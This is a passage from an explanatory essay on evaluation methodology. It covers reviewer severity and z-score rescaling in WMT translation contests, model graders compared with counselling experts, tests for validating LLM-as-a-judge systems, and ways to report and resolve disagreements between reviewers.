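$$\text{SRP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{e_1 \neq e_2} S(e_1, e_2)$$

Here *n* is the number of simulated tests. *S* is 1 if every statistically significant difference between systems in test *e*₁ has the same direction in test *e*₂, and 0 otherwise. The difference doesn't have to be significant in the second test.

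This is a strict measure, because one reversal counts as complete failure. If a test found 60 significant differences and each had an independent 99% chance of reappearing, all 60 would reappear only 55% of the time. One flaw is that a test that finds no significant differences counts as perfectly stable, since it has no findings to contradict. Finding none was unlikely here, because some systems were obviously weak. The worst German system averaged 2.96 error points per segment and the next worst 1.78.

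| Design choice | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer grades all translations of a document, compared with no grouping | About twice as stable | Much more stable |
| Reviewers have equal workloads, compared with very unequal ones | More stable | Less stable |
| Reviewers' scores are rescaled, with the recommended grouping and equal workloads | Slightly more stable in large tests, with a bigger gain in small ones | Modestly more stable |

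Giving each reviewer the same number of translations from every system, but not of the same documents, was much better than no grouping. It was still generally worse than pseudo-side-by-side grading.

Riley and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on workload to patterns in how the reviewers agreed. On a single document, two reviewers' rankings of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, compared with 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. The Chinese reviewers reached similar rankings once they had graded enough documents, but splitting the documents among more reviewers left each with too few. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, and training to reduce the noise in individual grades.

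The simulation may also have favoured unequal workloads in Chinese. The documents formed two sets, each with its own three reviewers. If a single reviewer grades each set, only nine tests are possible, so about one in nine pairs of simulated tests would use the same grades and agree automatically. A real repeat might use new reviewers, and relying on two people would be much riskier, as the calculations for averages showed.

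### Rescaling each reviewer's scores

Researchers can also try to correct for reviewers' severity after grading. They usually convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the reviewer's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that reviewer's scores. Every reviewer then has an average of 0 and the same spread.

Subtracting each grader's average would remove the false gap of 1.2 points between X and Y. But this is valid only if A and B graded equally good translations, so that their averages differ only because of severity. If X is really one point better than Y, A's batch is 0.6 points better than B's, because A graded mostly X's translations. Subtracting the averages removes that difference as if it came from leniency. X ends up at +0.32 and Y at −0.32, which reduces the real gap of one point to 0.64.

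The table shows how both problems depend on the assignment. A grades the stated share of X's translations and the remaining share of Y's.

| A's share of X | False gap before rescaling, if X and Y are equal | What remains of a real one-point gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, each system has its own reviewer, so rescaling makes any two systems look equal. In the middle row, comparing each reviewer's grades for X and Y, as in the study of research ideas, would preserve the full real gap between them. A many-facet Rasch model can do something similar if it covers all the systems together.

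Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that reviewers' scores differ in spread only because of their marking habits. Suppose a lenient reviewer marks one major error, worth 5 points, in 100 segments and nothing else. The standard deviation of that reviewer's scores is about 0.5, so the error counts as about 10 after the division. If a strict reviewer marks one major error in every second segment, the standard deviation is 2.5 and each error counts as 2. A major error therefore counts about five times as much when the lenient reviewer marks it. This makes sense if both reviewers saw similar translations and the strict one exaggerates, but not if the lenient one missed most of the errors.

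Riley and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reviewers who marked more errors, theorizing that experts rarely mark false errors but often overlook real ones. This had a less consistent effect on stability than z-scores did. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because rescaling helped most in tests that didn't follow their other advice.

In the 2020 contest, converting raw scores to z-scores changed the ranking of the Chinese–English systems. DeepMind's system fell from first to sixth, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. The eight machines' raw averages were within 1.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so a small correction was enough to reorder them. The z-score ranking only partly matched the ranking from the professionals' MQM grades. VolcTrans was first among the machines and DeepMind's system sixth in both, but DiDi's system was second by z-score and seventh of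 the eight under MQM.

### The 2025 contest

Language models now compete in these contests alongside specialised translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human grades for 16 language pairs. Reviewers used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two. In ESA, reviewers mark major and minor errors, then choose a score from 0 to 100.

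In the ESA part, two reviewers graded each segment, and the official score was an average without rescaling. Each hour of work included translations from several systems. All reviewers for a language pair also completed the same control task, which provided the overlap needed to estimate how harshly each one graded. The correlation between reviewers on that task varied widely. The table shows it for translation from English into six of the target languages.

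| Target language | Reviewers | Lowest and highest system averages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.9 and 78.5 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 1.7 and 94.9 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 10.5 and 87.5 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 79.8 and 90.3 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 39 | 70.5 and 88.4 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.5 and 9.8 | 0.17 |

Correlation tends to be higher when translations range from useless to good, and the Arabic translations had a much wider range than the Chinese or Maasai ones, though Ukrainian doesn't fit this pattern. The Arabic reviewers therefore weren't necessarily more careful than the Chinese ones. Correlation also isn't affected by constant differences in severity, so even a correlation of 0.96 doesn't mean that the three Arabic reviewers were equally strict.

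Kocmi and colleagues released the human judgments, but the official rankings combine all the reviewers. Their summary of the grading gives at most one correlation per language pair and no averages for individual reviewers. For Czech to German and English to Czech, it lists a single reviewer and no correlation, although the paper describes the graders for these pairs as a group of linguists, researchers and students. Perhaps one person did all the grading, or perhaps nobody recorded who gave which grade. Without that record, no later analysis could separate the reviewers' severity from the quality of the translations.

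Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16. In the 2021 study, professionals had ranked human translations first in both language pairs. Machine translation has improved a lot since then, but the reviewers were also different. For six languages, they were high-performing bilingual workers from the crowdsourcing company Toloka. If they missed subtle errors, as the crowd workers in 2021 seem to have done, they would have underrated the human translations.

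The Serbian grades had a problem that neither assignment nor rescaling would solve. The systems had to write in the Cyrillic alphabet, but some used the Latin one, which Serbian speakers also read easily. Some reviewers marked every word of these translations as an error, and the scores ranged from 10 to 90. Reviewers also failed to mark some words that don't exist in Serbian.

A translation researcher regraded 40 documents from nine sources and concluded that the contest may have underrated one of the systems that used the Latin alphabet and overrated two others. This is reviewer-by-model disagreement, because a reviewer who is strict about the alphabet penalises only some systems. A written rule on how to grade translations in the wrong alphabet would probably have helped more than any adjustment to the scores.

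### Several translations on one screen

For the 2026 contest, held in Budapest in November, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare several translations at once. The overview paper listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In this method, a reviewer sees several systems' translations of one document side by side, marks the errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each range of scores has a description. A score from 65 to 80, for example, means that the translation needs light proofreading.

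In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method with professional translators on English–Japanese translations from nine machine translation systems and a human. The differences in the table are averages on the 100-point scale.

| Translations per screen | Time per segment | Difference between two reviewers | Difference when a reviewer repeats a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
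| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 | 8.4 |

When reviewers saw one translation per screen, two of them typically differed by 20 points on the same translation, almost as much as the 22 points between the best and worst systems' averages. Showing three translations per screen cut reviewing time by 31% and reduced the typical difference to 17 points. Reviewers didn't become more consistent with themselves, and their rankings were only slightly more stable. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when reviewers saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

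Better instructions may help about as much. In a smaller test with one translation per screen, Zouhar and colleagues compared the older form of ESA with a version that had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and the described scale. The difference between reviewers fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

Side-by-side grading gives every system on a screen the same reviewer, but it also lets the translations affect each other's scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues chose each screen's translations at random, so this affected all the systems similarly. For the 2026 contest, WMT planned to sample weaker systems less and less as grading went on. Strong systems would then appear together more often, which could slightly narrow their lead over the weaker ones.

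The new method also makes it harder to compare scores across years. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an automatic grader entered in a related contest. The grader had to separate translations with errors from those without and match reviewers who had used the new method. The guidelines and score descriptions had changed, so its developers couldn't assume that the best cutoff on the 2025 grades would still work in 2026. They designed the grader to work well over a range of cutoffs.

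## Testing a model grader against experts who disagree: counselling transcripts

Developers of automatic graders try to match people's grades, but two professional translators can score the same translation 20 points apart. Anyone testing a model grader therefore has to decide how closely it should match the experts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared four model graders with 15 counselling experts who often disagreed with each other.

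### Eighteen sessions and fifteen experts

The experts read 18 conversations in Japanese between two language models, one playing a counsellor and the other a client with a problem at work. Three counsellors each spoke to the same six kinds of client. The first was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive. The second was GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt that required it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. The third was Claude 3 Opus with the same prompt. The models used as counsellors are now obsolete, but the model grading them is recent.

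The experts scored each session from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on overall quality and on four measures from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. The four measures were cultivating change talk (encouraging those reasons), softening sustain talk (responding well when the client argues for staying the same), partnership and empathy.

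Eleven of the 15 experts had at least ten years' experience, but the group did not train together for this task. In earlier studies, training people to use the full version of the scoring system took about 40 hours. Each expert chose how many clients to cover and rated all three counsellors' sessions with each of those clients. Between 8 and 10 experts rated each session.

The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 for four of the scores. By the usual formula, a value of 0.25 for one expert implies about 0.75 for the average of nine, so the panel's average is much more reliable than any one member's score. For softening sustain talk, the single-expert value was only 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so there was little sustain talk to soften.

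### Are the model graders further from the panel than an expert is?

Each model grader scored every session three times. On average across the five scores, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than the panel by 0.49 points, Fable 5 by 0.69, GPT-5.5 by 1.04 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 1.08. Whether these gaps are large depends on how far one expert's scores usually are from the other experts' scores.

Kiuchi and colleagues don't publish results for individual experts, but their standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how far one expert's scores are from the others'. For overall quality, the experts' scores for each counsellor had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If scores follow a normal distribution, one expert's score for a session would typically differ from the average of eight colleagues' scores by about 0.6 points. The table compares such estimates with the model graders' average absolute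 difference from the panel.

| Score | One expert (estimate) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Partnership | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Empathy | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Overall quality | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.93 |

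Claude was closer to the panel than a typical expert was on the first three scores. On change talk and partnership, it was about as close as possible, because an average of nine experts is about 0.2 points away from what a very large panel would give. But on softening sustain talk and overall quality, all four model graders were further from the panel than a typical expert was.

This comparison still understates the model graders' error on overall quality. An expert scores some sessions higher than colleagues do and others lower, and these differences tend to cancel over many sessions, while the model graders scored practically every session too high. The study's statistical model gives a standard error of 0.13 for the gap between a model grader's average and the panel's. That figure includes the variation in severity among experts, so the standard deviation of their severity is probably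 no more than about 0.13. Claude's gap of 1.17 is nine times as large. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 experts, but an expert as lenient as Claude would have been very unusual on this panel.

If each model grader were simply lenient, one could subtract its average gap. The average scores for overual quality show why that wouldn't be enough:

| Counsellor | Experts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
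|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.03 | 4.44 | 4.61 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | 3.22 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 4.14 | 4.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt | 3.25 | 4.36 | 4.53 | 4.69 | 5.00 |

The experts rated GPT-4-turbo a much better counsellor with the structured prompt, while GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated it worse. Subtracting GPT-5.5's average gap of 1.53 from its scores would give the three counsellors 3.1, 2.6 and 3.2, which still ranks the first two in the opposite order from the experts. This is reviewer-by-model disagreement, with a model grader as one of the reviewers.

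The written reasons suggest why the model graders and the experts disagreed. The model graders often rewarded polite wording and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained about premature advice and shallow reflection of the client's feelings. The model graders did better on narrower questions. All four ranked the counsellor with the one-line instruction last on change talk, partnership and empathy, as the experts did.

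### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Many researchers use a simpler test and accept a model grader if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, puts the "human agreement ceiling" at about 0.7. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a test of whether language models give in when users challenge them, reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and its model grader. It attributes most of the errors to ambiguous items. But the comparison uses only 30 items, so each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.3.

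Even with thousands of items, the test would set the wrong standard. Suppose two experts each give the right answer to 85% of yes-or-no items and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

or 74.5% of items. A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 85% of the time. The table gives the agreement for other levels of accuracy.

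| Grader's accuracy | Agreement with each expert |
|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% |
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 85.0% |

A grader that matches human agreement is therefore about as accurate as one expert, with plenty of room to improve.

This changes if experts make the same mistakes. Suppose both experts are still right 85% of the time, but on 10% of items both answer wrongly because they follow the same outdated guideline. Their other errors are independent. They now agree with each other on 90.6% of items, while a perfect grader still agrees with each of them on only 85%. A grader that follows the outdated guideline and makes no other mistakes agrees with each of them on 95%. The test would therefore reject the perfect grader and accept the one that follows the outdated guideline.

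The experts may also make no mistakes but have different standards, like the two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether an answer must remind users that they are talking to an AI. If such experts agree on 74.5% of items, a grader that always copies one of them agrees with that expert on every item and with the other on 74.5%, for an average of 87.25%. A grader that matches them where they agree and flips a coin elsewhere has the same average. Telling these two graders apart requires separate agreement figures for each expert.

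A model grader can also agree with people on most items yet miss most of the ones they reject. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. The models agreed with the majority of a group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a separate panel of five people. But the majority rejected only 5.5% of pairs, so approving every pair would have scored 94.5%. The models caught between 9% and 20% of the rejected pairs, while one person typically caught 47%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a test of 21 model graders, similarly warns that exact agreement overstates how well graders can tell answers apart.

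A useful check is to look only at items on which the experts agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model grader sorted responses into four categories by what happened to a model's original claim after a user disputed it. The grader's kappa with an expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that the categories are hard for everyone, but the grader also made many errors on responses that the experts found clear enough to agree on. When both experts chose the same category, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time. It matched them 85.2% of the time on the simpler question of whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

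### GDPval's and HealthBench's model graders

OpenAI's model grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on the same measure. Many of GDPval's comparisons are matters of preference, so "right" here can only mean the verdict most experts would give. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and 66% means that the model grader is right about 75% of the time. The model grader would therefore make roughly 40% more mistakes than an expert. A perfect grader would agree with the experts 82% of the time, 16 points more than the model grader did.

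In HealthBench, two physicians agree on about 78% of yes-or-no grades. On the other 22%, any grade a model gives matches exactly one of them. To agree with physicians 78% of the time on average, a model grader would therefore need to match only about 86% of the grades on which both physicians agree. It could contradict both physicians on the remaining 14% of those grades, as often as a third physician with the usual rate of agreement would. Reaching 78% would justify using the model grader as one more physician, which is a weaker claim than that it can replace a whole panel.

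The difference matters because averaging different physicians' grades cancels some of their mistakes, while a single model grader repeats its own. Using several model graders may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 HealthBench items that one automated grader got wrong by the physicians' standard. Three language models gave the same wrong grade 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been unrelated. Across the paper's datasets, the median of the three models' grades was never more accurate than the best single grader, though that is a hard standard to beat because the best grader was picked after seeing the results.

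### Comparing a model grader with each reviewer in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a more careful test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three reviewers and between 50 and 100 items. With reviewers A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Set A aside. For each item, check whether A's grade or the model's is closer to the grades from B and C. If they are equally close, both get credit.
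2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than A's, after subtracting an allowance from A's share because the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat with B and C, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

If three experts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, a perfect grader does at least as well as the excluded expert on 99.7% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the grader on 89.2%. So the test can detect a grader that is better than people. But if the experts share the blind spot described earlier, the figures are 90.0% for the perfect grader and 95.5% for the expert, and the grader would lose without the allowance. The test measures how well a grader agrees with the experts,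 which is the same as accuracy only if the experts' mistakes are unrelated.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

The test requires the same reviewers to grade every item, so it can't be applied directly to the counselling sessions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws at least three human grades for each item, replaces one with the model's grade, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this many times with different samples of items and grades. By default, the model passes if the results clearly show that it increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. If the reviewers' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the model may lower alpha to about 0.34. If their alpha is 0.80, the model may lower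 it only to 0.78.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each, the models passed in only 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is too little shared opinion for a model to match. Agreement among the counselling experts is far below that level for softening sustain talk and barely reaches it for their other ratings. The test can't be used on most HealthBench items because it needs three grades per item and most have only two physicians' grades.

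A model can pass this test while disagreeing with a minority of reviewers, so Omar and colleagues suggest running it separately for each group whose views matter. The test also doesn't account for who gave each grade, so if the same three people graded everything, a pass would be weaker evidence about other experts.

Another recent paper examines how many items need grades from more than one person. According to SnipVote's AI-generated summary (2026) of the September paper *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap*, tests in which pairs of reviewers share only 5% of items can lead to the wrong decision about using a model grader 25% of the time, and to the wrong choice of the best among ten model graders 65% of the time. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25%, unless the model grader is a borderline case. Choosing the shared items from the most informative parts of the data, instead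 of at random, can halve the rate at which good graders fail. These rates must depend on the total number of items, since a 5% overlap is ten items in a set of 200 and a thousand in a set of 20,000.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of validating a model grader and then discarding the human grades. It proposes treating expert grades as the main measurement, collecting them for only some items, and using the model's grades to help estimate the expert grades for the rest. In the counselling study, some expert grades for each counsellor would have been enough to show that GPT-5.5 overrated one counsellor far more than another.

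### Items with more than one defensible grade

In all of these tests, each reviewer gives a single grade. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, consider items for which more than one grade is reasonable. If a reviewer and a model grader each have to choose one, they may give different grades even when they view the item in exactly the same way.

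Suppose experts grade 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Sixty are clearly safe, 20 are clearly unsafe, and for the other 20 either grade is defensible. Out of caution, the experts call all 20 doubtful answers unsafe. Model grader P gets every clear case right but calls the doubtful answers safe. Model grader Q calls the doubtful answers unsafe, as the experts do, but calls 10 of the clearly unsafe answers safe.

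| Model grader | Matches the experts' single grade | Gives a defensible grade |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 100% |
| Q | 90% | 90% |

Q would score best on the usual test, but it lets half of the clearly unsafe answers through. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to select every grade they consider reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they compared five commercial models as graders of toxic language. The model chosen by common methods performed 34% worse than the model chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable grades.

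For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option can provide the same information as a range of scores, if reviewers are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On the counselling form, experts could have marked a range for softening sustain talk when the client never resisted. Their average scores for this skill were close to 3, the middle of the scale, while the model graders' were above 4. Perhaps the experts and the models had different habits for scoring a skill the counsellor had no chance to show.

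When several grades are allowed, reviewers may differ in how readily they accept more than one. One reviewer may accept a second grade at the slightest doubt, while another nearly always insists on a single grade. A model grader would then look better when compared with the first reviewer, because more of its grades would count as defensible. Guerdan and colleagues' statistical model allows for careless errors, but it assumes that all reviewers make them at the same rate and choose between acceptable grades in the same way. It would therefore not suit a panel whose experts differ like this.

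## Reporting and handling a split between two reviewers

Most studies still collect a single grade from each reviewer, so researchers have to decide what to publish when the grades differ. The earlier example of 100 comparisons shows how much that decision matters. Reviewer A recorded 50 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses for model X, and reviewer B recorded 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses.

### Three reports of one study

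The shortest report would be, "In 200 expert comparisons, model X scored 55% against model Y." That score counts each tie as half a win, but a reader could easily take it as the share of comparisons X won, which was 50% with reviewer A and 30% with reviewer B. The sentence also leaves out that the 200 verdicts cover only 100 pairs of outputs. The margin of error is 5.8 percentage points if all the verdicts are treated as independent, and 7.1 if each pair is treated as one data point. Either way the interval includes 50%, so X's lead could be due to chance.

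A second version adds "with a kappa of 0.32". A and B picked opposite winners on only five pairs, but a reader might conclude from this kappa that they often preferred different models. Two other reviewers who called no ties could produce almost the same summary. If each gave X 55 wins and they picked opposite winners on 34 pairs, X would again score 55% and kappa would be 0.31.

The researcher can also choose which agreement figure to report. For A and B, exact agreement is 51%, kappa is 0.32, weighted kappa is 0.43 and ordinal alpha is 0.55. On the pairs where both named a winner, they agreed 90% of the time. Researchers have the same choice in real studies. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. Three people graded the correctness of 43 answers from 0 to 2. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, but weighted kappa averaged 0.60. The paper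 concludes that the three people's consensus is a stable reference for testing a model grader, although they were unanimous on only 24 of the 43 answers.

Two agreement figures are better than one if they measure different things. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests an emotional-support system, gives the agreement between its model graders with and without ties. One pair of graders agreed 66% of the time with ties and 82% without. The same figures for A and B would be 51% and 90%, which suggests they differ mostly over ties. A reader would also need to know that the 90% covers 48 pairs to work out that there were five reversals.

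A full report needs only a paragraph and the table of counts from the original example, with A's verdicts in the rows and B's in the columns. The paragraph could read:

> Reviewers A and B compared the outputs of models X and Y on the same 100 requests. A preferred X's output on 50 requests, preferred Y's on 40, and called 10 ties. B preferred X's on 30, preferred Y's on 20, and called 50 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, X scored 55% with each reviewer, and the 95% confidence interval for their average is 48% to 62%. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 51 pairs and picked opposite winners on 5. On the other 44, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. The interval accounts for the choice of requests but not the choice of reviewers, so these results describe A's and B's judgments, not those of experts in general.

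A reader can use the table to recalculate every agreement figure above. The last sentence of the paragraph is a warning not to assume that other experts would agree.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for test questions in AI 800-3 (2026), which it summarises in *New Report*. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Human reviewers raise the same issue, though NIST's distinction doesn't cover them. A and B may be the only people whose opinions matter, or they may be a sample of many.

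### Six responses to a split

Once two reviewers have disagreed, a researcher can respond in several ways. Each suits a different kind of disagreement and loses different information.

| Response | What it suits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average the grades | Lapses, and differences in severity that offset each other | Who gave which grade |
| Have the reviewers discuss until they agree | Overlooked facts, misread instructions | The independence of the grades |
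| Let a third reviewer decide | Lapses by one reviewer | The minority view |
| Exclude a reviewer | Careless grading | An opinion that may be valid |
| Clarify the instructions and regrade | Different rules, different tie thresholds | The original grades, if the new ones replace them |
| Report each reviewer separately | Lasting differences of opinion | A single score or ranking |

Averaging reviewers' scores makes them more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single person's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.49 to 0.55, while the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. By the usual formula, a value of 0.5 for one reviewer implies 0.67 for the average of two. The higher value applies only to the average, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports separate values for a single reviewer and for the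 pooled mean. Averaging also can't fix a difference in reviewers' thresholds for calling a tie, since the pooled tie rate may describe neither reviewer.

A third reviewer has their own threshold for naming a winner rather than calling a tie. In 42 of the 49 disputed pairs, A named a winner and B called a tie, so the majority verdict depends mainly on that threshold. X's win rate would be 50% if the third reviewer always sided with A on the disputed pairs and 30% if they always sided with B. Having them grade all 100 pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts takes more work, but it would show whether their threshold is closer to A's or B's.

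Excluding a reviewer can make a disagreement about a few items look like a problem with that reviewer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. The paper's figures imply an alpha of less than 0.4 for the three examiners. Excluding one examiner raised alpha to 0.76, but keeping all three and leaving out three contested answers, all to the same question, raised it almost as much, to 0.73. Excluding the examiner would therefore have discarded 12 grades that mostly fit with the others', when the real problem may have been how to mark one question.

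Disagreeing with colleagues is a poor reason to exclude a reviewer, since that reviewer may be right. Better reasons are failing items with known answers or grading the same item differently when it is repeated. Exclusion may also achieve little. In HealthBench, removing seven unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

*Clarifying the instructions* would be the natural remedy for the bar exam question, and for A and B. A rule could say that a difference should decide the winner only if a user would notice it. Reviewers who regrade the same items may remember their first verdicts, though, so researchers should use new items if they can. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend a small pilot study, which reveals unclear instructions before the main grading starts, when there are no original grades to lose.

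Reporting each reviewer's scores separately is most useful when scores vary more between reviewers than between outputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts graded five AI systems' analyses of financial reports, and on some measures they agreed less than they would have by chance. The paper concludes that variation between reviewers outweighed variation between items. Its table of scores by reviewer lets readers check whether the experts still ranked the systems in a similar order.

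### Why the choice comes before the results

Some of these responses would greatly change X's results. The table also includes another common practice, dropping disputed items as too difficult.

| Decision | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool both reviewers | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Exclude B, or add a third reviewer who always sides with A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Exclude A, or add a third reviewer who always sides with B | 30% | 80% | 55% |
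| Drop the 49 disputed pairs | 55% | 71% | 63% |

Dropping the disputed pairs helps X because B disputed 25 of the 40 losses that A recorded but only 22 of the 50 wins. A researcher could justify any row of this table, so someone who tries them all and publishes the result they prefer can report a win rate anywhere from 30% to 55% from the same grades.

A plan that commits in advance to "a third reviewer" or "exclusion" also needs to specify the details. For averaging, the plan has to specify how ties count. For excluding a reviewer, it needs a cutoff, such as failing two of ten items with known answers. The plan should name the third reviewer, or specify how the researcher will choose one, before anybody knows which verdicts are in dispute. Reviewers who discuss their grades shouldn't know which model wrote which output or how each model is doing overall.

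Researchers need a rule for which items to regrade. If reviewers regrade only the pairs that one model lost, every changed verdict helps that model, as with the second opinions on GPT-5's losses in GDPval. Researchers who plan to report each reviewer's results separately should commit to publishing all of them, since they might otherwise leave the less favourable reviewer out of the final paper.

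### Whether discussion and training improve accuracy

Reviewers can reach much higher agreement on a second attempt. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the figures for SummEval, a benchmark in which three experts and five crowd workers rated news summaries from 1 to 5. The experts' kappa was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after a second round.

This comparison had no control group, so it can't show which part of the second round made the difference. It also can't show that the new scores were better, because qualities such as coherence have no answer key. If reviewers move towards their colleagues' scores, kappa rises whether the colleagues were right or wrong.

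Two reviewers can reach full agreement through discussion without becoming more accurate. Suppose they each answer 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make independent errors. Both are right on 64% of items, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. They then discuss every disagreement until they settle on one answer. This brings agreement to 100%, but they never discuss the 4% on which both are wrong. If the more confident reviewer always wins, and confidence is unrelated to being right, they settle on the right answer for half of the disputed items. Their final accuracy is 64% plus 16%, or 80%, the same as for one reviewer working alone. If the evidence persuades them to choose correctly three-quarters of the time, accuracy rises to 88%.

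*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on accuracy. At least two people read each paper in a set of language-technology papers and recorded how its authors had used human reviewers. The readers gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same task, and its answers matched the individual readers' original answers 74.8% of the time and the final consensus 79.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that discussion helped, because the consensus should have been no closer to an outside grader's answers if discussion had only replaced one person's mistakes with another's. But Krippendorff's alpha hardly changed, from 0.602 to 0.606, and the model's instructions seem to include examples from some of the same papers, which may have favoured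 the consensus. The task also had mostly factual answers.

Training has a mixed record in the studies described earlier. A tutorial, clearer guidelines and a scale with written descriptions brought translators' scores somewhat closer together, but all three changed at once. The psychiatrists in the mental health study still applied different rules after practising together. Neither study had correct answers to compare the grades with. A better experiment would train a random half of the reviewers and give everyone some items with known answers.

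Training can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using rules designed for high agreement. The reviewers agreed, but their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would think the two shows are equally violent.

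### One grade or a record of the disagreement

A single grade is easiest to justify when the question has a factual answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues argue that consensus labels can be expected to be closer to the truth than independent ones. In their task, alpha was above 0.8 for details that papers state explicitly, such as pay, and lower for judgments such as whether the guidelines were complete enough to reuse. If one reader finds a sentence about pay that the other missed, there is no need to record both answers.

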